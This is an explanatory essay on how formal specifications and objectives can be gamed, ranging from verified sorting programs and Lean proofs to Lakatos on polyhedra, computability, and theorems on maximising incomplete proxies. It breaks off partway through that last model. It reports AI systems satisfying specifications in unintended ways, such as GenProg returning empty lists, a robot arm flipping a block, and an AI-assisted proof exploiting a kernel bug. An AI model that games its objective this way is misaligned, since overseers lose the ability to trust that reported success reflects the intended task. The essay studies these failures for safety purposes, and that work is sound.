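# Can formal definitions of objectives be gamed? Formalising informal concepts and making proofs robust

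## What it means to game a formal definition

A formal definition is a rule, written in mathematics or code, that determines whether each case in its domain counts. People write such rules to stand in for informal concepts, which are what they have in mind when they use a word like "sorted" or "secure", or ask for something "low impact". An informal concept has no written rule and appears only in people's judgements about cases. Gaming a formal definition means satisfying it with a case that the informal concept excludes, whether or not anyone intends to. The problem arises wherever a machine checks or pursues a goal, because the machine works from the rule.

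Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes down only one requirement, that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. Given 3, 1, 2, a correct program returns 1, 2, 3, which passes. The empty list also passes, because it has no two numbers in the wrong order, and so does 1, 1, 1. A requirement like this is a specification, a formal definition of what a program, proof or agent has to achieve. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the empty list to explain a limit of software verification. A verifier proves that code meets its specification on every possible input, but it has no access to the original request in English. It will therefore certify a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list.

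The usual repair is to add a second clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, containing each number exactly as many times as the input does. For the input 3, 1, 2, only 1, 2, 3 meets both clauses. The empty list now fails because it lacks all three numbers, and 1, 1, 1 fails because it has two extra 1s.

Small changes in that second clause matter. In the quicksort *Case Study* from the tutorial for F\*, a programming language with built-in proofs, the specification requires a sorted output with the same members as the input. The tutorial describes this as intentionally a bit weak, since it accepts 1, 1, 2, 3 as an output for 3, 1, 2. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* shows a program that overwrites the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to its length. This gives the right answer for 3, 1, 2, so anyone who tried only that input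 would miss the error, but the program also returns 1, 2, 3 for 5, 9, 7.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it and favouring those that pass more tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs.

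### Two sets of cases

Let C be the set of cases that the informal concept accepts, and D the set that the formal definition accepts. For sorting, a case is an input together with an output. If C and D are the same, nobody can game the definition. Otherwise, the definition wrongly accepts some cases outside C or wrongly excludes some cases in C, and often does both. For example, it wrongly accepts the pair (3, 1, 2; empty list). If the programmer instead requires each number to be strictly smaller than the next, the definition wrongly excludes the correct output for the list 2, 1, 2, because 1, 2, 2 contains a tie. That list then has no acceptable output.

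AI systems that write specifications make both kinds of error. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of such systems, one model was supposed to require that two paired numbers share no common factor, but it required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Another model wrote an over-complicated condition that rejected correct solutions.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, put the matter precisely for programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. A specification there has a precondition P(x), which picks out the inputs x that the program must handle, and a postcondition Q(x, y), which relates an input to an acceptable output y. For each input the specification admits a set of outputs, A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}. Restrict attention to the inputs that satisfy P:

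- the specification is strong if there are such inputs and A(x) has exactly one member for every one of them;
- it is weak if A(x) has more than one member for some such input;
- it is infeasible if A(x) is empty for some such input;
- it is vacuous if no input satisfies P.

A definition of sorting that only requires the output to be in ascending order is weak. Also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input makes the definition strong for lists of numbers. If the order must be strictly ascending, the two requirements together are infeasible.

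Strength in this sense differs from correctness. "The output is the input reversed" allows exactly one output for every list, but it is the wrong specification for sorting. "Find any route from here to the station" allows many outputs and may be exactly what somebody wants. Weakness is still a useful warning, and one that people miss. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a specification, labelled strong by expert reviewers, for finding the common elements of two lists. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements found in both inputs, but it did not require the result to contain all of those elements, so the empty list satisfies it.

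A vacuous statement looks like a success, but it is true only because nothing can meet its conditions. For example, "every list that is both empty and longer than ten items comes out sorted" is true of any program. The example also shows that the harm from a mismatch between a formal definition and the informal concept depends on whether the definition appears in a theorem's conclusion or its conditions. When "sorted" is in the conclusion, the danger is that the definition accepts lists that aren't sorted. If it wrongly excludes a sorted list, the error usually gets noticed because the proof of a correct program fails. Wrongly excluded cases are the danger when the definition is in the conditions. If the formal definition of "list" leaves out lists with repeated numbers, a theorem about all lists doesn't cover them, and the proof still succeeds.

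The boundary of the set C is not always clear. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which might mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. Sorting is also more ambiguous when the items are records, such as customers sorted by age. Some users want customers of the same age to stay in their original order (a "stable" sort), and others do not care. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. That authority is enough to rule out the empty list, since nobody who asks for a sorted list would accept it. In the disputed cases, it is less clear that there is anything to game.

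### Why a search makes rare mismatches likely

A mismatch can be rare among all possible cases and still be the usual result of a search. Suppose a search draws programs at random and stops at the first one that passes the ascending-order check. Suppose also that one program in a million sorts correctly, and one in ten thousand is wrong but passes, perhaps by returning an empty list. Among programs that pass, wrong ones then outnumber correct ones by a hundred to one, so the search stops at a wrong program about 99% of the time. In general, if a is the chance that a draw is correct and b the chance that it is wrong but passes, the search ends in gaming with probability b/(a + b). A harder task lowers a, which makes gaming more likely even if b stays the same.

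A search for the highest score, unlike one that stops at the first pass, is also more likely to end in a loophole the longer it runs. Suppose one candidate in ten thousand exploits a loophole that scores above every honest answer. The chance that n independent draws include at least one such candidate is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 1% for a hundred draws, 63% for ten thousand and more than 99.99% for a hundred thousand. Optimisation pressure is how much effort goes into finding cases that score well on the formal objective. Real searches are seldom random, and a method that uses information about which direction raises the score may need far fewer draws.

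*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes gaming in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In one task, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Height was a proxy, a measurable substitute for the designers' actual objective. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A specification can therefore work well for years and then fail when the algorithm improves.

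People can also search for ways to game a definition before they rely on it. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an agent with access to the verifier tried to find wrong programs that would pass one specification for a change to the web framework Django. It wrote twenty candidates, and two wrong ones passed. Both depended on a quantity that the real software could obtain only by making an extra query. Another candidate passed both the verifier and the task's hidden tests, so it counted as a correct program in an unfamiliar form. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a program that passes in an unexpected way is gaming the specification.

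### Wrong statements, invalid proofs and models that do not fit

Mathematicians and programmers now write many proofs in proof assistants, such as Lean, which are programs that check formal statements and proofs. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement. Lean's kernel does only this. Other components help to build proofs, but the kernel checks what they produce, so a bug in one of them does not by itself admit a false theorem. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separated two questions about whether to believe such a proof: whether it is a derivation in the formal system, and whether it proves the theorem that someone claims it does.

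A proof can be correct and still be useless because it proves the wrong statement. For example, one can prove that a program that always returns the empty list gives output in ascending order, but the program does not sort its input. In mathematics, this error is called misformalisation, meaning that the formal statement does not match what the informal statement meant. Further checking of the proof does not fix it. The strictest procedure in the Lean reference manual compares a submitted proof with a trusted copy of the statement and runs several independently written kernels. Even then, one of the manual's remaining assumptions is that the trusted statement contains no human error and is not misleading.

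When a checker accepts an invalid proof, the fault is in the software. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and the bug was fixed an hour after his report. The formal statement matched the conjecture, but the proof was invalid. A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have the same bug, though Lean's developers (2026) note that Kumar had also found a way to exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda. Independent checkers help protect against this kind of failure,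 but not against misformalisation.

Finally, the statement and the proof can both be right about a model that does not match the world. A sorting program might compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. A proof that treats integers as unlimited in size can show that the program is correct. But on a machine with 32-bit integers, subtracting −2,000,000,000 from 2,000,000,000 overflows and gives a negative result, so the program puts the larger number first. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, had a similar fault. Its model of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the width of a number inside an instruction, but the real processor has one. Krakovna and colleagues also include simulator faults in this category, such as the one exploited by a simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the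 ground instead of walking.

Silva and colleagues list the CompCert fault among specification bugs, which is defensible because the model is part of what the specification is about. Keeping it separate is still useful in practice, because the two kinds of fault are found differently. A careful reader can find a missing rearrangement clause by studying the statement, but has to check the processor itself to find out how wide its field is.

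### Plato's featherless biped

A well-known story about gaming a definition comes from Diogenes Laertius, who reports in *Vitae philosophorum* that Plato was applauded for defining man as a featherless two-footed animal. Diogenes the Cynic then plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture room and said, "Here is Plato's man." The clause "having broad nails" was added to the definition as a result. *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007) traces the original phrase to Plato's dialogue the *Statesman*. Diogenes Laertius wrote centuries after the supposed event, so the story may well be legend, but the example works even if it is. Plato's definition wrongly accepts a plucked fowl, and it also wrongly excludes a person who has lost a leg, which the added clause does not fix.

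Nobody in the story concludes that the chicken is human, a point Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasises in *Similarity Clusters*. He argues that "featherless biped" was only a hint to lead a listener to some actual humans, whose many other shared features the listener could then observe. When the chicken appears, the audience already has a far richer concept of a human than the phrase provides, and can see that the chicken doesn't fit it.

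In *AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls Plato's definition of a human as a "featherless biped" a "sufficient pointer", because it separated humans from everything else an Athenian could see or think of. It stopped working when Diogenes made a new featherless biped by plucking a chicken. Adding "with broad flat nails" excluded the chicken, but someone with enough means could make a non-human with such nails, so patching a definition one case at a time leaves it open to new counterexamples. Armstrong's modern example is the proposal that an AI should maximise complexity. Complex things now tend to be valuable too, but a powerful system with that goal would fill the world with complex things of no value.

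In a later post, *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*, Armstrong argues that such definitions sort existing things fairly well but possible things very badly, so they become less useful as an AI gains the power to make new things. One reader objected that some definitions don't have this problem, since penguins are birds because they descend from birds, and nobody can change the past. Another answered that an AI with the goal of happy humans could still make microscopic smiling faces whose shape depended causally on what humans are like. The exchange doesn't settle whether a definition by origin could be strict enough, but it shows that Armstrong's argument applies most strongly to definitions by surface features.

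It also applies less to sorting, because the domain of a sorting definition already contains every pair of finite lists and no one can add a new kind of list to it. A definition of "human" or "happy" has to work for things that do not exist yet.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can address whether anyone could prove that a rule matches a concept, given that the concept is not a mathematical object. The history of mathematics supplies definitions that people have long tried to break. Surviving those attempts is a reason to trust a definition, though there may still be an undiscovered counterexample.

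Theorems can cover every case, including cases nobody has thought of, and some concern what happens when a search maximises a proxy. They hold within a model, so, as with a proof about a processor, it still matters whether the model matches the real system.

Reports of failures in verified software show that careful people with good tools get specifications wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many errors remain unnoticed. Reviewers who audit a whole collection of formal statements can find an error rate for that collection, though it depends on their own reading of what each informal original meant. Experiments provide the best evidence about causes because they can change one thing at a time, such as the strength of an AI system or the wording of its task. Scoring is their weak point, because experimenters usually need a second formal test of correctness to count how often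 a system games its specification, and that test can have gaps too.

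## Whether a definition can be shown to match an informal concept: arguments and cases from mathematics

A proof derives formal statements from other formal statements. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a formal definition of "sorted" accepts exactly the lists that people would call sorted. The proof needs a premise about what people would call sorted, and once that premise is written in mathematical language, it is another formal rule. The proof then shows only that the two rules agree, and the second rule is as open to doubt as the first. So it seems that no proof can show that a definition matches an informal concept.

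Mathematics starts from undefined terms for a similar reason. A rigorous author defines each new term using earlier ones and deduces each new theorem from earlier ones. Landsman explains in *Rigour from rules* that neither process can go back forever, so some terms have no definition and the axioms have no proof.

People who write computer-checked proofs face this difficulty in practice. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to prove the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. No number satisfied the attempt's definition of "prime", so the theorem was vacuous. DeDeo and Duede argue that nobody can deduce that a formal statement adequately represents an informal one. Mathematicians instead gather evidence by trying a definition on test cases, as programmers test code, until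 further tests add little. Sidharth Hariharan, who works on the formal proof of a result about packing spheres, told them that some errors go unnoticed until someone tries "something very bizarre or very deep".

In *Squeezing arguments*, the philosopher Peter Smith (2010) rejects the general claim that a proof cannot involve an informal concept. He points to a textbook proof that a person could calculate certain functions by following rules, even though those functions are not what logicians call primitive recursive. Nobody doubts this proof, although "could calculate by following rules" is an informal phrase. The argument about sorting is also weaker than it appears. Everybody agrees that a sorted version of 3, 1, 2 contains a 3, and this informal premise is enough to prove that a program returning the empty list is wrong. It is much harder to find enough such premises to determine exactly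 what a concept covers.

### Replacing the concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that a definition could do its job without capturing a vague concept, because it could replace the concept. He called this procedure explication. De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's description from 1950: the transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept into a new, exact one. Carnap had four requirements for the new concept, which Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates with Carnap's own example, the replacement of "warmer", as a matter of sensation, by "temperature":

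- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept. Physicists can state rules for temperature that refer to thermometers.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to formulate general laws or theorems. Temperature appears in the ideal gas law.
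- Simplicity: the rules for the concept, and the laws that contain it, are simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, this requirement comes last and serves to choose between candidates that already meet the others.

Similarity requires agreement only in most cases. On a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and Carnap would not count this against the definition of temperature. Astronomers made a comparable choice in 2006, when they defined "planet". They had discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, and had no accepted definition that settled whether it was a tenth planet. The definition they adopted excludes Eris and also Pluto, which they knew most people counted as a planet.

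The aim of explication is to find a good replacement for a concept rather than a definition that matches it, and people can judge a replacement by what they manage to do with it. In *Proof and Prejudice*, Tanswell (2012) worked through formalising a short proof about covering a chessboard with missing squares, recorded the decisions he had to make, and concluded that formalising a proof is closely related to explication.

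P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He wrote that offering scientific definitions to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is like giving a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder thinks philosophers usually quote this remark without the reasoning behind it. Strawson's reasoning was that everyday concepts serve purposes that scientific ones do not, such as pleading in court or judging somebody's character, and that philosophical puzzles grow out of those uses. For example, the same bowl of water can feel warm to one person and cold to another, which may lead someone to conclude that it is really neither. A thermometer reading does not help with this puzzle. Strawson wanted the philosopher to find the faulty step in that person's reasoning and explain why it had looked sound.

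The strength of the objection depends on who is entitled to change the question. Physicists who replace "warmer" with "temperature" are choosing a tool for their own work. A programmer whose client asked for a sorted list is not entitled to change the question, and neither is a mathematician who says she has settled somebody else's conjecture. If she proves a more fruitful statement instead, the original conjecture is still open. A mismatch between an explication and the informal concept is therefore justified only for people who have accepted the replacement.

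### Cases that nobody foresaw

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, gave a reason to expect mismatches between definitions and informal concepts, however carefully people write the definitions. Zayton (2022) quotes his best-known example in *Open texture, rigor, and proof*. Someone sees a cat in the next room, and the creature later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It might be an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle which. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture.

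Zayton compares three ways of making open texture precise. In the first, a concept has open texture if there are cases where a competent speaker may reasonably either apply it or refuse to. This makes open texture much like ordinary vagueness, as with "tall". In the second, it must always be possible for an object to turn up for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact settles whether the concept applies. In the third, which Zayton thinks is closest to Waismann's example, further detail can always overturn a judgement based on a description. For example, an animal that looks and purrs like a cat could turn out to be a robot.

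An informal concept can leave some cases undecided, but a formal definition must include or exclude every case. How it classifies an undecided case is neither right nor wrong until people decide whether the concept applies. Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped failed on a clear case, since everyone could see at once that a plucked fowl was not a man.

Waismann thought that mathematical concepts have no open texture, because people can describe a mathematical object completely. He was probably wrong about informal mathematics, since mathematicians once argued fiercely about whether negative and complex numbers were numbers. Stewart Shapiro and Craige Roberts, whose work Zayton discusses, hold that rigorously defined concepts such as "prime natural number" have no open texture, but that many informal concepts do. A proof that uses such an informal concept is at risk, because mathematicians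 would have to keep checking its lemmas (intermediate results) against cases that its author never considered.

Set theory reduces this risk by limiting which new cases can turn up. If every mathematical object is a set, any new candidate for a concept must be a set too, much as any new case for sorting must be a finite list. Zayton doubts that this protection is complete, because mathematicians may say they work in set theory while thinking with other concepts, and they still disagree about whether there is one universe of sets or many. Even so, open texture does not show that a definition can never match a concept.

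### Squeezing a concept between two definitions

In the 1960s the logician Georg Kreisel described a way to prove that an informal concept and a formal definition cover the same cases. In the general pattern, as Smith sets it out, one formal condition is plainly sufficient for the informal concept and another is plainly necessary, so the concept lies somewhere between them. This alone may be of little use. For example, among men, "tall" lies between "over seven foot" and "over five foot", which leaves most of the difficult cases undecided. But if a theorem shows that everything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, the informal concept must cover exactly the same cases as both conditions.

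Kreisel's example was logical validity for sentences of first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some", in which "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties of objects. "If somebody admires everybody, then everybody has an admirer" is valid because it stays true whatever objects replace the people and whatever relation replaces admiring. The reverse, "If everybody has an admirer, then somebody admires everybody", is not valid. It becomes false when people are replaced with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "admires" with "is greater than", because every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all of them.

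Kreisel explained intuitive validity as truth in all structures. A structure consists of some objects together with an interpretation of the non-logical words as applying to them. His argument has three steps:

1. If someone can derive a sentence by the standard rules of logic, it is intuitively valid. Each rule leads only from valid sentences to valid sentences, so a chain of such steps does too.
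2. If a sentence is intuitively valid, it is true in every set-theoretic model. A model is a structure whose objects form a set, so a sentence that is true in all structures is true in all models.
3. If a sentence is true in every set-theoretic model, someone can derive it by the standard rules. This is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929.

The steps form a loop, so exactly the same sentences are derivable, intuitively valid and true in every model.

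The argument shows that the formal definition never accepts a sentence that is false in some structure. This was in doubt because logicians reason about all sets at once, and the collection of all sets is too large to be a set, so it is not the domain of any model. A sentence true in every model might therefore be false in some larger structure. The completeness theorem rules this out, because any sentence true in every model has a derivation, and by the first step of the argument, a sentence with a derivation is true in every structure, however large.

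Only the third step is a theorem about formal definitions. The first two contain the informal concept, so people have to accept them on reflection. Kreisel thought people already accepted both. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) reports his argument that long before Alfred Tarski supplied the modern definition of truth in a model, logicians recognised that Gottlob Frege's rules, published in 1879, were valid, so they must already have had a concept of validity to judge the rules by. Kreisel thought the second step was evident to anyone who grants that logic applies to mathematical structures.

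Smith's version makes the second step even harder to doubt. It assumes only that a sentence is invalid if some interpretation in the natural numbers makes it false, as "is greater than" does for the second sentence about admirers. The usual proof of completeness shows that any sentence with no such counterexample has a derivation. So someone with no opinion about which large sets exist can still accept the argument.

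Philosophers disagree about which informal concept the argument is about. Hartry Field presents it as a result about the intuitive notion of validity. Smith replies that no single intuitive notion is definite enough for the argument to work. For example, the inference "The cup contains some water; so it contains some H2O molecules" cannot have a true premise and a false conclusion, but people may hesitate to call it logically valid because it depends on chemistry. They also disagree about whether everything follows from a contradiction. In standard logic it does, but relevance logicians, who want the premises of an argument to bear on its conclusion, reject this.

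Smith therefore separates three levels: a jumble of initial ideas about validity, a sharper but still informal concept of truth in all structures, and the formal definitions. Kreisel's argument connects the second level to the third. Moving from the first to the second requires decisions that other people could make differently, so Strawson's complaint about changing the subject can arise again there. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* similarly concludes that arguments of this kind fail to capture one informal notion of validity. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes find a related problem in Aristotle's syllogistic, where logicians can choose between several non-equivalent systems of models and so need a criterion for preferring one.

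Dean and Kurokawa quote a remark by the logician Stephen Read that shows how much the argument depends on its first step. A logician who rejects some of the classical rules can make the same argument with rules she does accept, provided she has a completeness theorem for them, and will get a different set of valid sentences. The argument is still useful because it reduces a question about infinitely many sentences to two informal premises that most logicians find obvious.

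Few other concepts allow this argument, because it needs a sufficient condition and a necessary condition that are both widely accepted and turn out to be equivalent. It fails even for second-order logic, a close relative of first-order logic. In second-order logic, "every" can also range over properties, and Gödel's later work on incompleteness implies that no mechanical system of sound rules yields every sentence that is true in all its standard models, so the two conditions are not equivalent.

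### Euler's formula and the meaning of "polyhedron"

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, wrote the best-known account of a definition being challenged. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) presents an imagined classroom discussion of a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750, with the real history in footnotes. The formula concerns the value of V − E + F, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices (corners), edges and faces of a polyhedron. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and Euler found the same answer for prisms, pyramids and other solids.

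The teacher presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes one face and nothing else, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the remaining faces until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The cube's five squares become ten triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
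3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was 1 all along, and it was 2 before the first cut.

One pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face and no edges. This refutes a step of the proof, but the formula still holds for the cube. The teacher then requires the triangles to be removed from the boundary, but the pupil shows that this also fails if they are removed in the wrong order. Other pupils then produce solids for which the formula is false.

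| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Star polyhedron with twelve five-pointed faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Picture frame with diagonal joints at the corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Simon Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube around 1812, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

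Lakatos calls the first response monster-barring. Baskent (2012), in *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics*, describes monsters as objects that people did not have in mind when they proposed the conjecture. The pupil Delta defends the formula by denying that the new solids are polyhedra. He says a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. To exclude the joined tetrahedra, he adds that exactly two polygons must meet at each edge. He excludes the star polyhedron by ruling that the sides of a polygon may not cross. To exclude the picture frame, he requires that, through any point in space, some plane must cut the polyhedron in a single polygon. The frame fails this requirement because any plane through a point in its opening cuts it in two separate pieces.

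Delta insists each time that he is only stating what he always meant. The formula is unchanged, but it covers fewer solids than a reader would expect. Lakatos took the rule about planes from an 1890 paper by Ernest de Jonquières. He notes that the rule also excludes some dented solids without tunnels, for which nobody had questioned the formula. Another pupil sarcastically proposes defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The theorem would then have no counterexamples, but it would be uninformative. Lakatos found that a mathematician had seriously suggested this definition in 1860.

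Exception-barring keeps the definition of "polyhedron" unchanged and states the restriction in the theorem. One version lists the known exceptions, as in "the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels". There is no guarantee that such a list is complete, and this one isn't, because the joined tetrahedra are an exception with neither a cavity nor a tunnel. The other version restricts the theorem to a class of solids that seems safe, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The theorem is then true but excludes many solids for which the formula also holds, such as an L-shaped block, which is not convex but gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

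In lemma-incorporation, which Lakatos preferred, mathematicians use the proof to find the right restriction. They look for the step that fails for the counterexample and make that step a condition of the theorem. All four of the awkward solids in the table fail at the first step of Cauchy's proof, because the rest of the solid cannot be stretched flat once a face is removed. So the theorem should cover only polyhedra that pass this test. Another counterexample is a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It passes the stretching test, but the exposed part of that top face is a ring, and a line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge does not divide it in two. The second step of the proof relies on every diagonal creating a new face, so the theorem must also require faces without holes.

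Zayton notes that this method works only if the proof is detailed enough for someone to trace a counterexample back to a particular step. Another drawback is that the conditions now describe what Cauchy's proof requires, whereas Euler had asked about polyhedra. The conditions can also be too strict. If the front and back of the picture frame are each a single ring-shaped face, with no joints at the corners, the frame has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. The formula then holds, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, even though the frame fails both conditions.

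The disputed solids eventually led to better mathematics. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the formula turned out to pick out a class worth distinguishing, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. It does so only if no face has a hole, as the frame with ring-shaped faces shows. Under that condition, each tunnel through an ordinary connected solid lowers the total by two, which explains the jointed frame's total of 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each of which contributes 2.

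It is hard to say whether Lhuilier's hollow cube counts as gaming the definition of "polyhedron". The definition was too broad if people's concept already excluded the cube, but if their concept included it, the definition was fine and Euler's formula was false. Zayton treats such solids as cases of open texture, which the existing concept didn't settle and mathematicians had to decide by deliberation. They could consider reasons such as consistency with other theorems, but those who wanted to keep the formula also had a motive to redraw the concept to fit it. Designers who patch an AI system's objective after each failure have a similar motive.

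### Computability

The definition of a computable function has had a different history. In the 1930s logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical method could decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it was valid. Someone who finds such a method can present it, but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible method, because a method that the definition wrongly excludes might work.

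Several definitions appeared within a few years. Recursive functions start from simple operations, such as adding one, and build others by combining them, repeating them, and searching for the smallest number that meets a condition. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus represents calculation as the substitution of one expression into another. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one square at a time, on a tape that never runs out. By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions cover the same functions on the natural numbers. The proofs show how to imitate each kind of calculation within another. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are exactly the functions that a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper.

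Agreement of this kind is impressive, but definitions that agree can still share an omission. The definition of the primitive recursive functions allows repetition but not open-ended search. It covers addition, multiplication, powers and nearly every function in ordinary arithmetic. A simple programming language in which every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts can compute exactly the same functions. The two definitions look quite different but are equivalent, and both are too narrow to include every computable function.

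The proof Smith mentions shows that the primitive recursive functions don't include every function a person can calculate. Someone can mechanically list the definitions of all primitive recursive functions of one number, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Now let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A person can calculate d(n) by finding the definition of fₙ on the list, applying it to n and adding one. But d differs from every fₙ at n, so it is not on the list and is therefore not primitive recursive.

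The same trick does not work against Turing machines, because some machines run for ever on some inputs. The calculation of d(n) might therefore never finish, and no mechanical method can remove all the machines that fail to stop. The failure of this trick does not show that every other attack would fail.

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing argued from what a human computer could do at each step, rather than from agreement between definitions. A computer was then a person who did calculations for a living. The computer works on squared paper, which Turing simplified to a single strip. There can be only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The computer can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same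 number. The number of relevant states of mind is finite too, for much the same reason as the number of symbols. Any complicated operation breaks down into simple ones, each of which changes at most one symbol or moves the computer's attention a limited distance. A machine with one internal setting for each state of mind can therefore reproduce the whole calculation.

The argument explains why no method could fall outside the definition, which equivalence proofs alone do not do. Dean and Kurokawa report that Kreisel found it "quite convincing", but thought the principles behind it were more delicate than those behind his own argument about validity. Turing admitted that any argument for his claim had to appeal to intuition and would therefore be mathematically unsatisfactory.

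Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, tried to reduce the appeal to intuition to a few explicit postulates about algorithms. An algorithm moves from one state to the next in separate steps. Its states are mathematical structures, and relabelling the objects in them does not change how it works. Each step depends only on the values of a fixed, finite collection of expressions. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, for instance, needs only the two current numbers and the remainder from dividing one by the other, however large the numbers are. Apart from its input, the algorithm starts with only basic operations that are beyond doubt computable. Without this postulate, an "algorithm" could start with a complete table of answers to a problem that no machine can solve.

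Dershowitz and Gurevich prove from these postulates that any function on the natural numbers that such an algorithm computes is recursive. The proof builds on Gurevich's earlier theorem that a simple kind of program can imitate, step for step, any process that satisfies the first three postulates. The argument has the same form as Kreisel's squeeze. A person can follow the rules of any Turing machine, so any function such a machine computes is computable in the informal sense. Any function computable in the informal sense is computed by an algorithm that satisfies the postulates, so by the theorem it is recursive and a Turing machine can compute it.

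The middle claim is still informal. Someone could accept the theorem but deny that the postulates cover every way of computing, perhaps because they imagine a device that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Smith would say that this person has sharpened a loose idea in a different direction. Before anyone theorises about it, "can be computed" leaves open whether a person or a machine does the computing, which physical laws apply, and whether the answer must arrive within a reasonable time. The concept becomes definite enough to be the subject of the thesis only after people settle on step-by-step calculation with symbols.

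Equivalent definitions therefore support the thesis to the extent that they were unlikely to share a mistake. Recursive functions, lambda calculus and Turing machines came from different starting points, and since the 1930s nobody has found a rule-following calculation that they do not cover. The loop language and the primitive recursive functions also agree, but only because both limit every repetition in advance. Anyone who uses several definitions to support a new proof has to ask whether the definitions share such a restriction.

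## Theorems about maximising an incomplete objective

Leaving something out of an objective is more dangerous than leaving some computable functions out of a definition of computability, because a system that controls the omitted thing may be able to use it up to raise its score. Several groups have proved theorems about when this happens and how much can be lost.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Their model has four parts:

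- True utility depends on every feature, and rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
- Proxy utility depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of those.
- Every feature costs something. Raising any feature raises the total cost, which has to stay within a limit.
- Each feature has a lower bound and cannot fall below it.

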